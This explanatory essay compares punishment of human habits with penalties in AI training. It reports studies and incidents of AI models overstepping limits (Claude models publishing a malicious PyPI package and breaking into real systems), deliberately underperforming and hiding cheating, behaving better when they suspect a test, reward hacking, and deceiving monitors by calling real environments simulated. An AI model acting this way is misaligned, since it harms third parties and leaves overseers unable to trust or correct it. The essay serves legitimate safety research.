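In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, tried to train two reasoning models not to act covertly. Covert actions included lying, withholding information, deliberately breaking rules and underperforming on purpose. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure…* reports that the rate of covert actions fell from 13.0 to 0.4 per cent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in o4-mini. The tests covered more than 180 environments, many of them very different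 from those used in training.

The training combined a penalty with other methods. The researchers gave the models written principles, including "no covert actions", and taught them to reason about these before acting. They used both examples to imitate and reinforcement learning, and added ordinary requests so that the models would not become too cautious. The results therefore can't show how much a penalty would have achieved alone.

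Some covert actions remained. In some cases a model quoted the principles correctly but still broke them, and in others it misquoted them to justify its actions.

The larger difficulty is that the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and did so more explicitly after the training. The researchers edited the reasoning to see whether this affected behaviour. The models took covert actions more often when statements about being tested were removed, and less often when they were added. Part of the improvement may therefore exist only when a model suspects a test, as with the students who rarely bit their nails around other people.

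The editing experiment shows that awareness of a test can reduce covert actions, but it does not show that this awareness explains the whole drop from 13.0 to 0.4 per cent. Working that out would require knowing how often the models suspected a test before and after training, and how much that suspicion changed their behaviour. Even then, a model might respond to signs of a test without mentioning them.

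*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separately measures whether a model mentions being tested without being asked (unprompted awareness) and whether it can tell tests from real use when asked (prompted awareness). Deleting a sentence such as "this is likely a test" removes the mention but may leave the model's ability to recognise tests intact. The case study also collects examples from real use so that researchers can check whether the task or the simulated environment reveals the test.

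A model's behaviour can depend on such cues even if the model isn't scheming. It may have learned a habit that appears only in situations resembling its training, or it may use the cues to pursue different aims in different settings. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that these two explanations predict the same behaviour during the test, so test results alone can't distinguish them.

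OpenAI and Apollo Research also tested how durable the training was. They gave one model a hidden goal of sabotaging a hypothetical "GPT-5", then trained it against covert actions. The sabotage became less common, but prompts designed to provoke it could still elicit it. In another experiment, they gave a safety-trained model further training for performance alone. Covert actions increased again, and the model referred to the principles less often. Kutasov and colleagues' training on documents and stories held up better under later reinforcement learning, though the models and tests were too different for a direct comparison.

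A later paper by researchers from the two organisations, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), proposes a way to measure whether a model is mainly seeking reward. It illustrates the problem with an earlier experiment in which a program earned points in a game by collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run to the right. As long as the coin stayed there, the program scored the same as if it had learned to look for the coin.

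## Evidence from inside models and from models in use

When a language model stops producing a penalised output, researchers can't tell from its training scores what it has learned, as in the coin game. To find out what training changed, they can look inside the model or study what it does when it has a long task and real tools.

### Gone or merely unused

When a penalised output disappears, training may have removed the parts of the network that produced it, or it may have left them in place but inactive. Inactive parts can become active again, for example after further training.

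Researchers first have to find the relevant parts of the model, often with a linear probe. *The Story So Far*, a guide to the field's jargon on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains linear probes using an AI with only three neurons. The researcher prompts it about cats in various contexts and averages the activations to get a pattern associated with cats. Researchers can find a pattern associated with insults in the same way, then check whether it remains after training.

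Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) warn in *Don't Say It!* that an internal feature can represent a concept clearly but have little influence on what the model writes. Researchers who find a feature therefore also strengthen or weaken it to see whether the behaviour changes.

Lee and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied how training reduces toxic language in GPT-2, an early language model. They used DPO, which makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. Afterwards, the components that promoted toxic words were almost unchanged, but the model activated them less. When the researchers made these components easier to activate, the toxic language returned. They concluded that training had bypassed the model's ability to produce toxic text without removing it.

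Yang, Sondej and colleagues later disputed part of this account in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* They found that a minority of the improvement came from reduced activity in the toxic neurons and most came from small shifts across many other neurons, which together steered the model away from toxic words. This doesn't suggest that training erased the model's ability to produce toxic language.

Neither study shows that an old ability is more likely to survive penalties than other training. Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so the ability might survive training on good examples just as well. Lee and colleagues brought the toxicity back by altering the network, which an ordinary user can't do. Their result shows that the behaviour could return, but not how likely it is to return in use.

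### Forbidden words in a game of Taboo

In the game of Taboo, a player describes a target word without using several closely related words, and another player tries to guess it. Candussio and colleagues used 194 Italian cards to compare three ways of forbidding words: listing them in the prompt, blocking the model from writing them, and altering the model's internal state.

For the third method, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's activations into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They found the feature that responded most strongly to each forbidden word and pushed the model's activations away from it. The prompt in this condition didn't mention the forbidden words.

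The table gives results for descriptions by Gemma, a small model from Google, except in the last column, which combines descriptions from all the models tested. In the middle column, Gemma also guessed the target, and succeeded if the target was among its ten most likely words.

| How the words were forbidden | Descriptions that followed the rules (%) | Targets Gemma guessed within ten tries (%) | Targets people guessed (%) |
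|---|---|---|---|
| Listed in the prompt | 91 | 11 | 23 |
| Blocked during writing | 96 | 17 | 38 |
| Altered internal state | 56 | 21 | 31 |

Gemma followed the rules on 34 per cent of cards with no restrictions, so altering its internal state had some effect. Candussio and colleagues suggest that this method left the underlying associations intact, which would explain why the descriptions remained informative. But 44 per cent of those descriptions broke the rules, and a forbidden word is usually an excellent clue. The researchers didn't directly measure whether the forbidden concepts stayed active.

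The blocked condition gives a small example of displacement. In almost all the remaining failures, the model wrote the target word itself, which ruins the game. The researchers hadn't blocked that word or told the model to avoid it. This fits the softmax formula, since the target is an obvious candidate to gain probability when the task is to describe it. No training took place, though, so the model hadn't learned this substitution from a penalty.

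An earlier experiment by Cywiński and colleagues, cited by Candussio and colleagues, gives better evidence that a word can stay active inside a model that doesn't say it. They trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it, then recovered the word from the model's activations. They could also recover it without looking inside the model, so it was not very well hidden. As in many experiments on misbehaviour that returns with a cue, the model was trained to imitate examples, not penalised.

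### Good behaviour that depends on recognising a test

Looking inside a model can also help explain why a behaviour is missing from a test. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, discusses one case in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment in Anthropic's tests, apparently in part because it recognised them as tests. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of this recognition, the model misbehaved more often. Such recognition may be one reason Sonnet 4.5 almost never used blackmail in the test that Kutasov and colleagues describe, but did worse in unfamiliar situations.

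Anthropic has since looked for the same signs in newer models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the procedure for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this was connected to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 per cent of transcripts, and Mythos 5.1 in 35 per cent.

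cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no indication of how this awareness changes behaviour, or even in which direction. The direction isn't obvious. In the experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, models took fewer covert actions when their reasoning said they were being tested. But a model that thinks nothing around it is real may also become careless, as some Claude models did in 2026.

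### Four break-ins during security tests

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises built by the same outside partner. The models had to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

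Claude Mythos 5 caused the most serious incident. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which people install most Python software, after spending much of the session trying to register an account. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One of them leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's live database.

Anthropic found that the models were reckless across the incidents, meaning they were willing to cause harm to complete their task, and that their reasoning was biased towards whatever let them continue. It found no attempt by the models to hide evidence of their actions. It also searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from its own tests and training, and found no other case as serious.

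These findings don't cover a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

Even in the four cases, the models' statements are harder to assess than their actions. Mythos 5 kept writing that the internet it was using was simulated. Anthropic showed other copies of the model the same evidence, one piece at a time, and they judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, only 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions were followed by a clear statement that the evidence was real.

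Anthropic then edited the evidence and reran the model from the moment before it committed to the malicious package. Adding signs that the site was real raised the share of runs in which the model said it might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the model went ahead in about 45 per cent of runs either way. It abandoned the original plan only when a line of text stated outright that the site was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22 per cent of runs.

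The model's statements about the danger could therefore change a great deal without any change in its actions. If a developer penalised the model for admitting in its reasoning that the site might be real, it might stop admitting this but keep uploading, much as in the experiment by Baker and colleagues.

The model also acknowledged possible harm more often when told that the operators wouldn't see its answer. When Anthropic paused the task and asked the model whether its actions might cause real harm, it acknowledged the possibility in 13 per cent of answers. This rose to 27 per cent when the question described the answer as a private note.

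Anthropic also used a tool that translates activations into written explanations. At 44 of the 234 steps where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the explanation indicated that the environment was real. The tool sometimes makes things up, so Anthropic treats this as only weak evidence that the model had doubts it didn't express. This evidence and the private notes leave open whether the model's stated belief was sincere, although Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading.

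### Stopping the models during a task

In another incident, an unreleased research model lost its target when the exercise automatically shut down the target machine. The model searched for it and broke into a system belonging to someone else. Anthropic reran this part with an added instruction saying that the model could end the task if a fault had made it impossible, and that it would not be penalised for doing so. The model then gave up every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

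The new instruction also gave the model a way to stop, which may have been enough by itself, so the result doesn't establish that the model had kept going because training had penalised giving up. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that caused the fourth incident tried eight times to abandon its own impossible task, but the command didn't work.

Anthropic also tested what would have happened if software had blocked dangerous actions as the models attempted them. The permission system in Claude Code, its programming tool, would have blocked 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions. In a small number of reruns, the model often responded to a block by trying something similar, which the system also blocked. Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, generally stopped the attack after a block and went back to gathering information.

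The same obstacle led one model to look for a substitute and another to stop. These reruns don't show what either model would have learned from a penalty, because a penalty changes the model's weights, while a block affects only the current task.

### Looking for the cause in training

Incident records rarely show whether a penalty caused a behaviour, because developers change many things between models. Even with access to its own training data, Anthropic couldn't find a single cause of the biased reasoning.

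Its account does include one penalty, for asking unnecessary questions. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first version's training included a few exercises designed to teach the model to respect boundaries. For example, the task might be impossible, and the model would earn a reward only if it accepted failure without trying to get round the obstacle. The second version's training left out these exercises and added the penalty. Employees found the second version much more usable, and it did only slightly worse in alignment tests, so Anthropic released that one.

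A penalty for unnecessary questions could plausibly teach a model to continue when it should check. But Anthropic made both changes at once, so comparing the two versions can't show which change mattered.

Anthropic now thinks it was a mistake to leave out the exercises, and a later experiment supports this. The experiment took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and continued training it with a wider range of such exercises. The copy's average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10 where higher means more biased, fell from about 5.2 to about 2.8. The released model scored 4.1. This is good evidence that the exercises help, but it doesn't rule out a harmful effect of the penalty.

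Under the update rule, a training exercise that rewards the model only for stopping at an obstacle discourages every workaround, including those the developer didn't think of, provided the scoring can recognise that the model has stopped.

Measurements taken during training gave little warning of the incident, because the problem appeared to be shrinking. A classifier flagged mild forms of biased reasoning in 3.4 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes early on and 2.0 per cent near the end. Most often, the model argued that it could break a rule because the tests wouldn't check. In certain computer tasks, it also excused risky or dishonest actions by saying that the environment was simulated. The rate of this fell from 0.65 to 0.14 per cent.

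The model was right that the environments in those computer tasks were simulated, but Anthropic still considers the behaviour concerning. During the incident, the model applied the same reasoning to the real internet. Anthropic isn't sure how closely the mild forms in training are related to the severe one.

In a more controlled test, Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 in environments that encouraged reward hacking. In a simplified simulation of an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, this version carried out the attack in 38 per cent of runs, while none of the eight production models did so. Rewarding one kind of cheating can therefore encourage more serious misconduct elsewhere, but the result doesn't show that penalising the cheating would have prevented that misconduct.

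In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5. The two newer models took such actions only after saying that the environment was simulated, which was true this time, so it is unclear how they would behave on the real internet. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

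### Reasoning text as evidence

Anthropic checked whether one of its monitors, a language model that reviews transcripts after the event, would have caught the break-ins. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's reasoning described the environment as simulated and the monitor treated this as true. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent. A developer who used the monitor with the reasoning included to decide what to penalise would have missed almost all of the behaviour.

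Ignoring the reasoning isn't a general solution. With the unreleased research model, the monitor flagged the transcript only because the model's reasoning mentioned the harm it caused. When Anthropic removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged nothing.

This is one reason developers want to keep the chain of thought informative. But a model may still leave out something relevant, even under a policy like OpenAI's, which rules out scoring the chain of thought during training.

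*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A penalty need not have caused either change, because a more capable model may need to write less to reach the answer.

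In response, Anthropic's interpretability team, led by Lindsey, is developing monitors that read activations directly. Anthropic already uses some in production, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

### Narrow improvements and a cancelled release

Lindsey also writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This agrees with the audit results in *Teaching Claude Why*. Lindsey is summarising the team's experience with all alignment training, so the statement doesn't show whether penalties generalise better or worse than other methods.

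Serious problems can still be present when a model is almost ready for release. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back for further directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, adds that the model failed to follow instructions in internal tests and tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers.

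Neither report identifies the cause. A penalty for unnecessary questions, like the one Anthropic used, might lead to the failure to check back, but nothing indicates that OpenAI used one. Training might also have rewarded finishing tasks so strongly that penalties for deception made little difference, or the penalties might have missed the forms of deception that the later tests found. To tell these explanations apart, OpenAI would have to change one suspected cause, retrain the model and repeat the tests.

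## Where the comparison between human habits and model training fails

Counts of a person's nail biting and of a chatbot's unwanted behaviour can fall in the same way for different reasons. Evidence about one is a guide to the other only where those reasons match, and they differ in several respects.

### What keeps the behaviour going

Nail biting is rewarding in itself. Koritzky and Yechiam note that many nail biters report relief from stress. A bitter polish makes biting unpleasant but doesn't remove that relief, and a wristband does neither.

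Their trial offers weak evidence that this matters. The students also played a gambling game in which some decks of cards paid a steady 20 points and others brought equally large wins and losses. Students with wristbands who chose the risky decks more often had improved less five months later, but there was no such link among students with polish. Koritzky and Yechiam suggest that people who chase gains despite frequent losses struggle most when biting is still as rewarding as before. However, this was the only significant result among 24 correlations, so it could easily be due to chance.

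A penalised output often gives a model nothing like the relief a person can get from a habit. When Zhao and colleagues' model completed "This man is a" with a swear word, the scores did not favour swearing. The model presumably swore because such words were fairly likely in the text it had learned from. Once training had made them rare, there was no unmet need to bring them back.

Therapists and developers therefore need different information to predict what will replace an unwanted behaviour. If Nora starts chewing her cheek, it is probably because chewing relieves the same tension as biting, so a therapist should ask what the habit does for the person. The disguised falsehood in the three-output example gained probability only because it was already the most likely alternative, so a developer should ask which outputs the model already tends to produce and which of them score well.

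The comparison is closest for reward hacking, because cheating can still raise the task score after the developer adds a penalty. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, successful cheating still scored higher than honest failure after a half-point penalty, and the model continued to cheat.

Training that rewards cheating may also encourage it in other settings. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, measuring how often each model exploited flaws in eight test environments. In every pair, the trained model did so more often, with relative increases of 32 to 170 per cent. A rate of 10 per cent, for example, would rise to about 13 per cent with the smallest increase and 27 per cent with the largest. The researchers don't know whether the models had been rewarded for similar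 exploits during training or had generalised from harmless reasoning.

A therapist can't stop biting from bringing relief, but a developer can repair the test that rewards cheating. Psychologists call removing a reward in this way extinction, and the developer can use it as well as punishment. Every bite may also bring the patient relief for the rest of their life, whereas a model in ordinary use receives no score, so any cheating there comes from what training left in its weights.

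### Knowing what the punishment is for

Punishment can fail to change a person's behaviour because they don't know what caused it. Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A cognitive pathway to punishment insensitivity*, studied this with a computer game in which people earned points by clicking on two planets. After a while, clicking on one planet sometimes brought a pirate ship, which took some of the player's points. Clicking on the other planet was just as good a way to earn points, but brought a harmless ship.

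Of 404 people in three experiments, 104 worked out which planet to avoid. Another 191 avoided it only after the researchers explained the rule, and the remaining 109 mostly failed to avoid it even then. The three groups disliked losing points about equally but differed in what they believed caused the losses.

Training doesn't require the model to have a belief about what caused a penalty. The algorithm matches each output with its score and adjusts the weights, so a model can't fail to learn from a penalty by attributing it to the wrong action. The update changes the weights slightly, but it doesn't normally leave the model with a record of having lost a point on a particular answer.

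People also keep learning as they act. *Two notions of a goal* points out that a system whose training has ended still pursues its goals but no longer learns from the results. If Nora leaves off the polish, she learns from her next bite that biting no longer tastes bitter. A chatbot in use can't learn from experience that the penalty has stopped, although it may read something in a prompt that suggests nobody is checking.

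### Whether reward becomes the model's goal

A person who expects punishment may try to avoid it for its own sake. It is less obvious that a model trained with penalties will try to avoid them. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that researchers too readily assume that a system trained on rewards will try to get rewards.

Turner gives the example of a machine whose trainer presses a button whenever the machine puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, which were probably about rubbish and bins. If the machine later learns how the button works, it has no particular reason to want the button pressed, because training never strengthened any computations about the button. By the same reasoning, a penalty would weaken whatever led to the penalised output without giving the model anything like a fear of penalties.

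Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected in a comment on the essay. He argued that a system that understands the world well will tend to get more reward by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to do the task. Training should therefore favour systems that aim for reward.

The dispute depends partly on what the system tries during training. If doing the task and earning the reward always coincide, training can't favour one aim over the other. Steve Byrnes, another researcher, replied that a system might then acquire either aim or both, and that a capable one might avoid situations that would change its aims. He still preferred a weaker version of Turner's claim, that such systems won't necessarily try to maximise reward.

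Lukas Finnveden found this less convincing when the scores always differ a little from what the developer wants. With human raters, a model can almost always score slightly higher by working out what the rater will like. For example, when a rater prefers praise, a chatbot that aims to please the rater will score higher than one that aims to give sound advice.

The writer Gwern rejects more of the argument and, according to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, considers reward to be the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner had also not yet analysed systems that start out as language models when writing the essay. This gap matters for chatbots because a chatbot has usually been trained on a great deal of text about rewards and AI training before it receives its first score, so it may already have thoughts about reward that further training can strengthen.

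Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 that were saved at different points in its reinforcement learning and had no safety training. They trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. For some copies, the documents said that an automated grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. For others, the documents said that the grader rewarded honesty, while the leadership wanted the task finished by any means. The documents did not describe how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

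Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for a coding task. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader believed to reward finishing the task (%) | Grader believed to reward honesty (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40 | 24 |
| Late in training | 87 | 9 |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed a similar pattern. In tests of coding style, the models also sided with the grader more as training went on, though the increase was small or uncertain for some kinds of task.

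Training on reward hacking had a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues measured how far a model's coding style shifted towards whatever it believed the grader preferred. The average shift was 33 percentage points in an ordinary version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and 86 points in a version trained to hack rewards. In another model, Kimi K2.5, the average shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

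These results count against only part of Turner's essay. Turner defined a "reward optimizer" as a system that reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. Højmark and colleagues measured something broader, which includes a model that satisfies the grader to achieve something else. But Turner also saw no strong reason to focus on the idea that AI systems would mainly pursue reward. That position is harder to defend now that researchers have seen a model's honesty change by 78 points depending on its beliefs about a grader.

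A model like the late version of o3 is more like a person who anticipates punishment than the update rule alone would suggest. It resembles someone who has been told the rules, as in the second half of the planets game, because it acts on what it has learned about graders and needn't remember any penalty. Højmark and colleagues warn that penalising such a model may change only its beliefs about what graders reward in a particular setting. It might then behave like the boy in Baer's study, who sucked his thumb less only during the cartoons that Baer interrupted.

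### Gains and losses

People don't treat a loss as simply the opposite of a gain. *Carrot or stick*, from Washington University in St. Louis, describes a 2015 test of this by Jan Kubanek, Lawrence Snyder and Richard Abrams with 88 students. The students judged whether they had heard more clicks in the left or right ear, or seen more flashes on the left or right. They earned a random sum from 5 to 25 cents for a correct answer and lost that sum for a wrong one.

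Students tended to repeat a choice after a gain and avoid it after a loss. Larger gains made them more likely to repeat it, but the size of a loss made no difference. Overall, losses had two to three times as much influence as gains. Losing even five cents showed a student that the answer was wrong, which may be why losing 25 cents had no greater effect.

Studies of how people choose between risks give a similar ratio. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found that people weigh losses about 1.96 times as heavily as gains. This ratio describes how people weigh possible outcomes when they choose, which may not match how strongly an actual loss changes a habit.

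Rewards and penalties differ in how they change people's behaviour, as well as in how strongly. In *Dissociable influences of reward and punishment on adaptive cognitive control*, 65 people worked for rewards and risked penalties of 1, 5 or 10 cents. Larger rewards made them faster without making them noticeably less accurate, while larger penalties made them slower and more accurate. Counting losses as negative gains, at any fixed weight, could not produce both effects.

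Nora might therefore respond differently to losing a coin for every bite than to earning one for every hour without biting, even if the totals were the same. Nobody has shown this for nail biting, though. In the 1979 trial by Adesso, Vargas and Siddall, the groups with negative and positive incentives did not differ significantly, but each was very small.

Scoring a model −1 for a falsehood and 0 for honesty produces the same average update as scoring it 0 and 1, because the zero point is arbitrary. The model has no equivalent of loss aversion that would make the penalty more powerful than the reward.

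This equivalence holds only if the model trains on its own current answers. If a developer instead uses answers from an older model, adding the same amount to every score also pushes the new model to imitate those answers, good and bad alike. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* shows that this can be useful because it keeps the model close to answers the developer has scores for. The choice between rewards and penalties can therefore matter in AI training too, but this is because of how developers collect and use the answers, and it is not evidence of how losses affect people.

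### Volunteers, placebos and controls

Participants in nail-biting trials usually want to change. Koritzky and Yechiam advertised for nail biters who wished to quit, and the students who joined had typically tried to quit three times before. They consented, knew which treatment they were receiving and could leave, and many stopped using the polish. A child whose parents paint bitter polish on her nails may not have agreed to the treatment.

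Unlike a person in habit therapy, a model doesn't volunteer for training, hope that it will work or drop out. It may refuse a task or give up on one, but the trainer can score that response like any other. A placebo is meant to reproduce the effects of being treated and expecting to improve, so it has no direct counterpart in ordinary training. When a developer tests a penalty, it is more useful to ask which other effects of training could have produced the same change than whether the penalty "beats placebo".

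A second copy trained without the penalty is an imperfect control, because penalties also make the scores more variable, which could disturb the model's behaviour whatever the penalties target. Psychologists deal with a similar problem by using a yoked control, like the rats that received the same shocks as the punished rats whatever they were doing. The method also works with rewards. In the control condition of *Differential Operant Conditioning of Emotional‐Motivational and Sensory‐Discriminative Pain Responses*, participants received money in the order in which an earlier participant had earned it by distinguishing or avoiding painful stimuli.

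A developer could do the same with penalties. If the detector penalised 12 of 64 answers in one training step, the developer would take a point from 12 randomly chosen answers by the control copy. Random penalties favour no particular output on average, so they would show how much of the change comes from noisier scores. If flattery fell just as much in the control copy, the developer couldn't attribute the drop to the detector.

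Controlling for expectation requires a different method, because a model may respond to what it believes about the grader. Højmark and colleagues' invented documents can be used for this, since they change the model's beliefs without scoring its answers. In the early version of o3, both sets of documents brought promise-breaking well below its usual rate, even the set in which the grader rewarded finishing the task. The researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty made the model more honest in general. This resembles the improvement in Davidson's placebo group, who had only heard facts about nails. Without a second set of documents for comparison, a researcher could have mistaken this general effect for an effect of the model's beliefs about the grader.

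### Hiding on purpose

Kawahito and colleagues' patient knowingly hid his skin picking, but Cundy and Gleave's models could have learned to evade the detector without any intent. Training made undetected lies more common because they scored higher, and it would have done so even if the models had no representation of a detector.

Researchers sometimes describe such results as if the model had planned them. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI scheming with earlier attempts to teach language to apes, argues that the findings often don't justify words that imply beliefs and goals. In one of its examples, researchers showed models transcripts and asked whether they came from a test. The models often answered correctly, and the researchers called this "evaluation awareness". But classifying a transcript when asked doesn't show that a model notices when it is being tested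 and acts on it.

Intent can be defined without settling whether a model has a mind. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes a test by Ward and colleagues, under which an agent intended an outcome if it would have acted differently had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. Suppose Nora bites her nails in the bathroom, and her flatmate never finds out. If Nora would have stayed on the sofa had she been certain that her flatmate wouldn't notice, then she went to the bathroom to avoid being noticed, and was hiding intentionally. She wasn't hiding intentionally if she would have gone anyway, because she bites when she looks in the mirror.

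For a chatbot that disguises its falsehoods, the equivalent is to make it believe that no detector will catch open ones. If it returns to open falsehoods, it was disguising them partly to avoid detection. If it keeps disguising them, the disguise is more likely a habit that training selected.

Researchers cannot easily be sure that a model believes what they want it to. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a model's beliefs depend heavily on context, and that models readily respond to a described situation by playing a role. A chatbot told that nobody is watching may therefore act out a story about an unwatched AI. It may also suspect a test, and Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that treated a choice between the grader and the user or developer as a test and sided against the grader. Partly to avoid this, Højmark and colleagues changed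 the models' beliefs through documents instead of stating the grader's preference in a prompt.

A stronger experiment would apply their method to a penalised model. Researchers could take two copies of a chatbot that has learned to disguise falsehoods and, without penalising either any further, have one read about a new detector that catches vague wording and the other about a new detector that catches omissions. If each copy then avoided the form of disguise its own detector was supposed to catch, past penalties couldn't explain the difference, because both copies had received the same ones. That would justify speaking of intent to avoid detection, especially if the result held for several detectors and kinds of falsehood.

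Existing evidence falls short of this, but some of it is suggestive. In one transcript, the late version of o3 planned to break its promise and wrote, "This is explicit deception". Højmark and colleagues also cite a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Read literally, that is a plan to avoid detection. But it is a single case, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always match what drives its actions. Researchers could apply Ward and colleagues' test directly by rerunning the task with a convincing guarantee that nobody would examine the score.

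*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that even good evidence of a deceptive mechanism may not show where the objective behind it came from. If the prompt or training already gives the model a reason to deceive, the behaviour isn't evidence that the model has a further goal of its own. A model could intentionally hide its cheating because training had rewarded high scores, without having any lasting plan against its developers.

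If training has selected a disguise without the model intending to hide, the disguise should stay the same when the developer introduces a better detector, so the new detector has a good chance of catching it. A model that hides intentionally might change its disguise as soon as it learns about the new detector, before receiving any penalty from it.

### What carries over

Both punishment and penalties depend on detection, though in different ways. In the third planets experiment, 94 people faced punishments with the same average loss. Clicking on the bad planet gave some of them a 10 per cent chance of losing 40 per cent of their points, and others a 40 per cent chance of losing 10 per cent. The frequent, mild punishment worked better, and more of the people who faced the rare, severe one kept clicking on the bad planet even after the researchers had explained the rule. The players lost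 only points in a game, so the result doesn't support scolding children more often, but it does suggest that making a rare punishment harsher works less well than making it more consistent.

Under the simple update rule, a model wouldn't show this difference. A 10 per cent chance of losing 4 points and a 40 per cent chance of losing 1 both lower an output's average score by 0.4, so their average effect on the model is the same, although the rarer penalty makes training noisier. Detection fails in model training when the misses follow a pattern, as they did with the real detectors in Wong and colleagues' experiments. So developers should worry more about whether the falsehoods a detector misses have something in common than about how many it misses.

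Strengthening an alternative also helps in both cases. The planets game was unusually favourable to punishment because the safe planet was as rewarding as the dangerous one, and the players who worked out the rule switched to it. Nora's alternative, clenching her fist, probably brings less relief than biting. Her therapist can make up some of the difference with practice and her flatmate's praise.

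A developer has an easier task in one respect, because the developer sets the scores and only has to score the honest answer above the alternatives. But the model has to produce that answer before training can reward it. Zhu and colleagues found that a penalty redistributes probability according to how likely the model already was to give each answer. If a chatbot never admits that it skipped a check, the developer first has to teach it to with examples, much as the therapist has Nora practise clenching her fist before she needs it.
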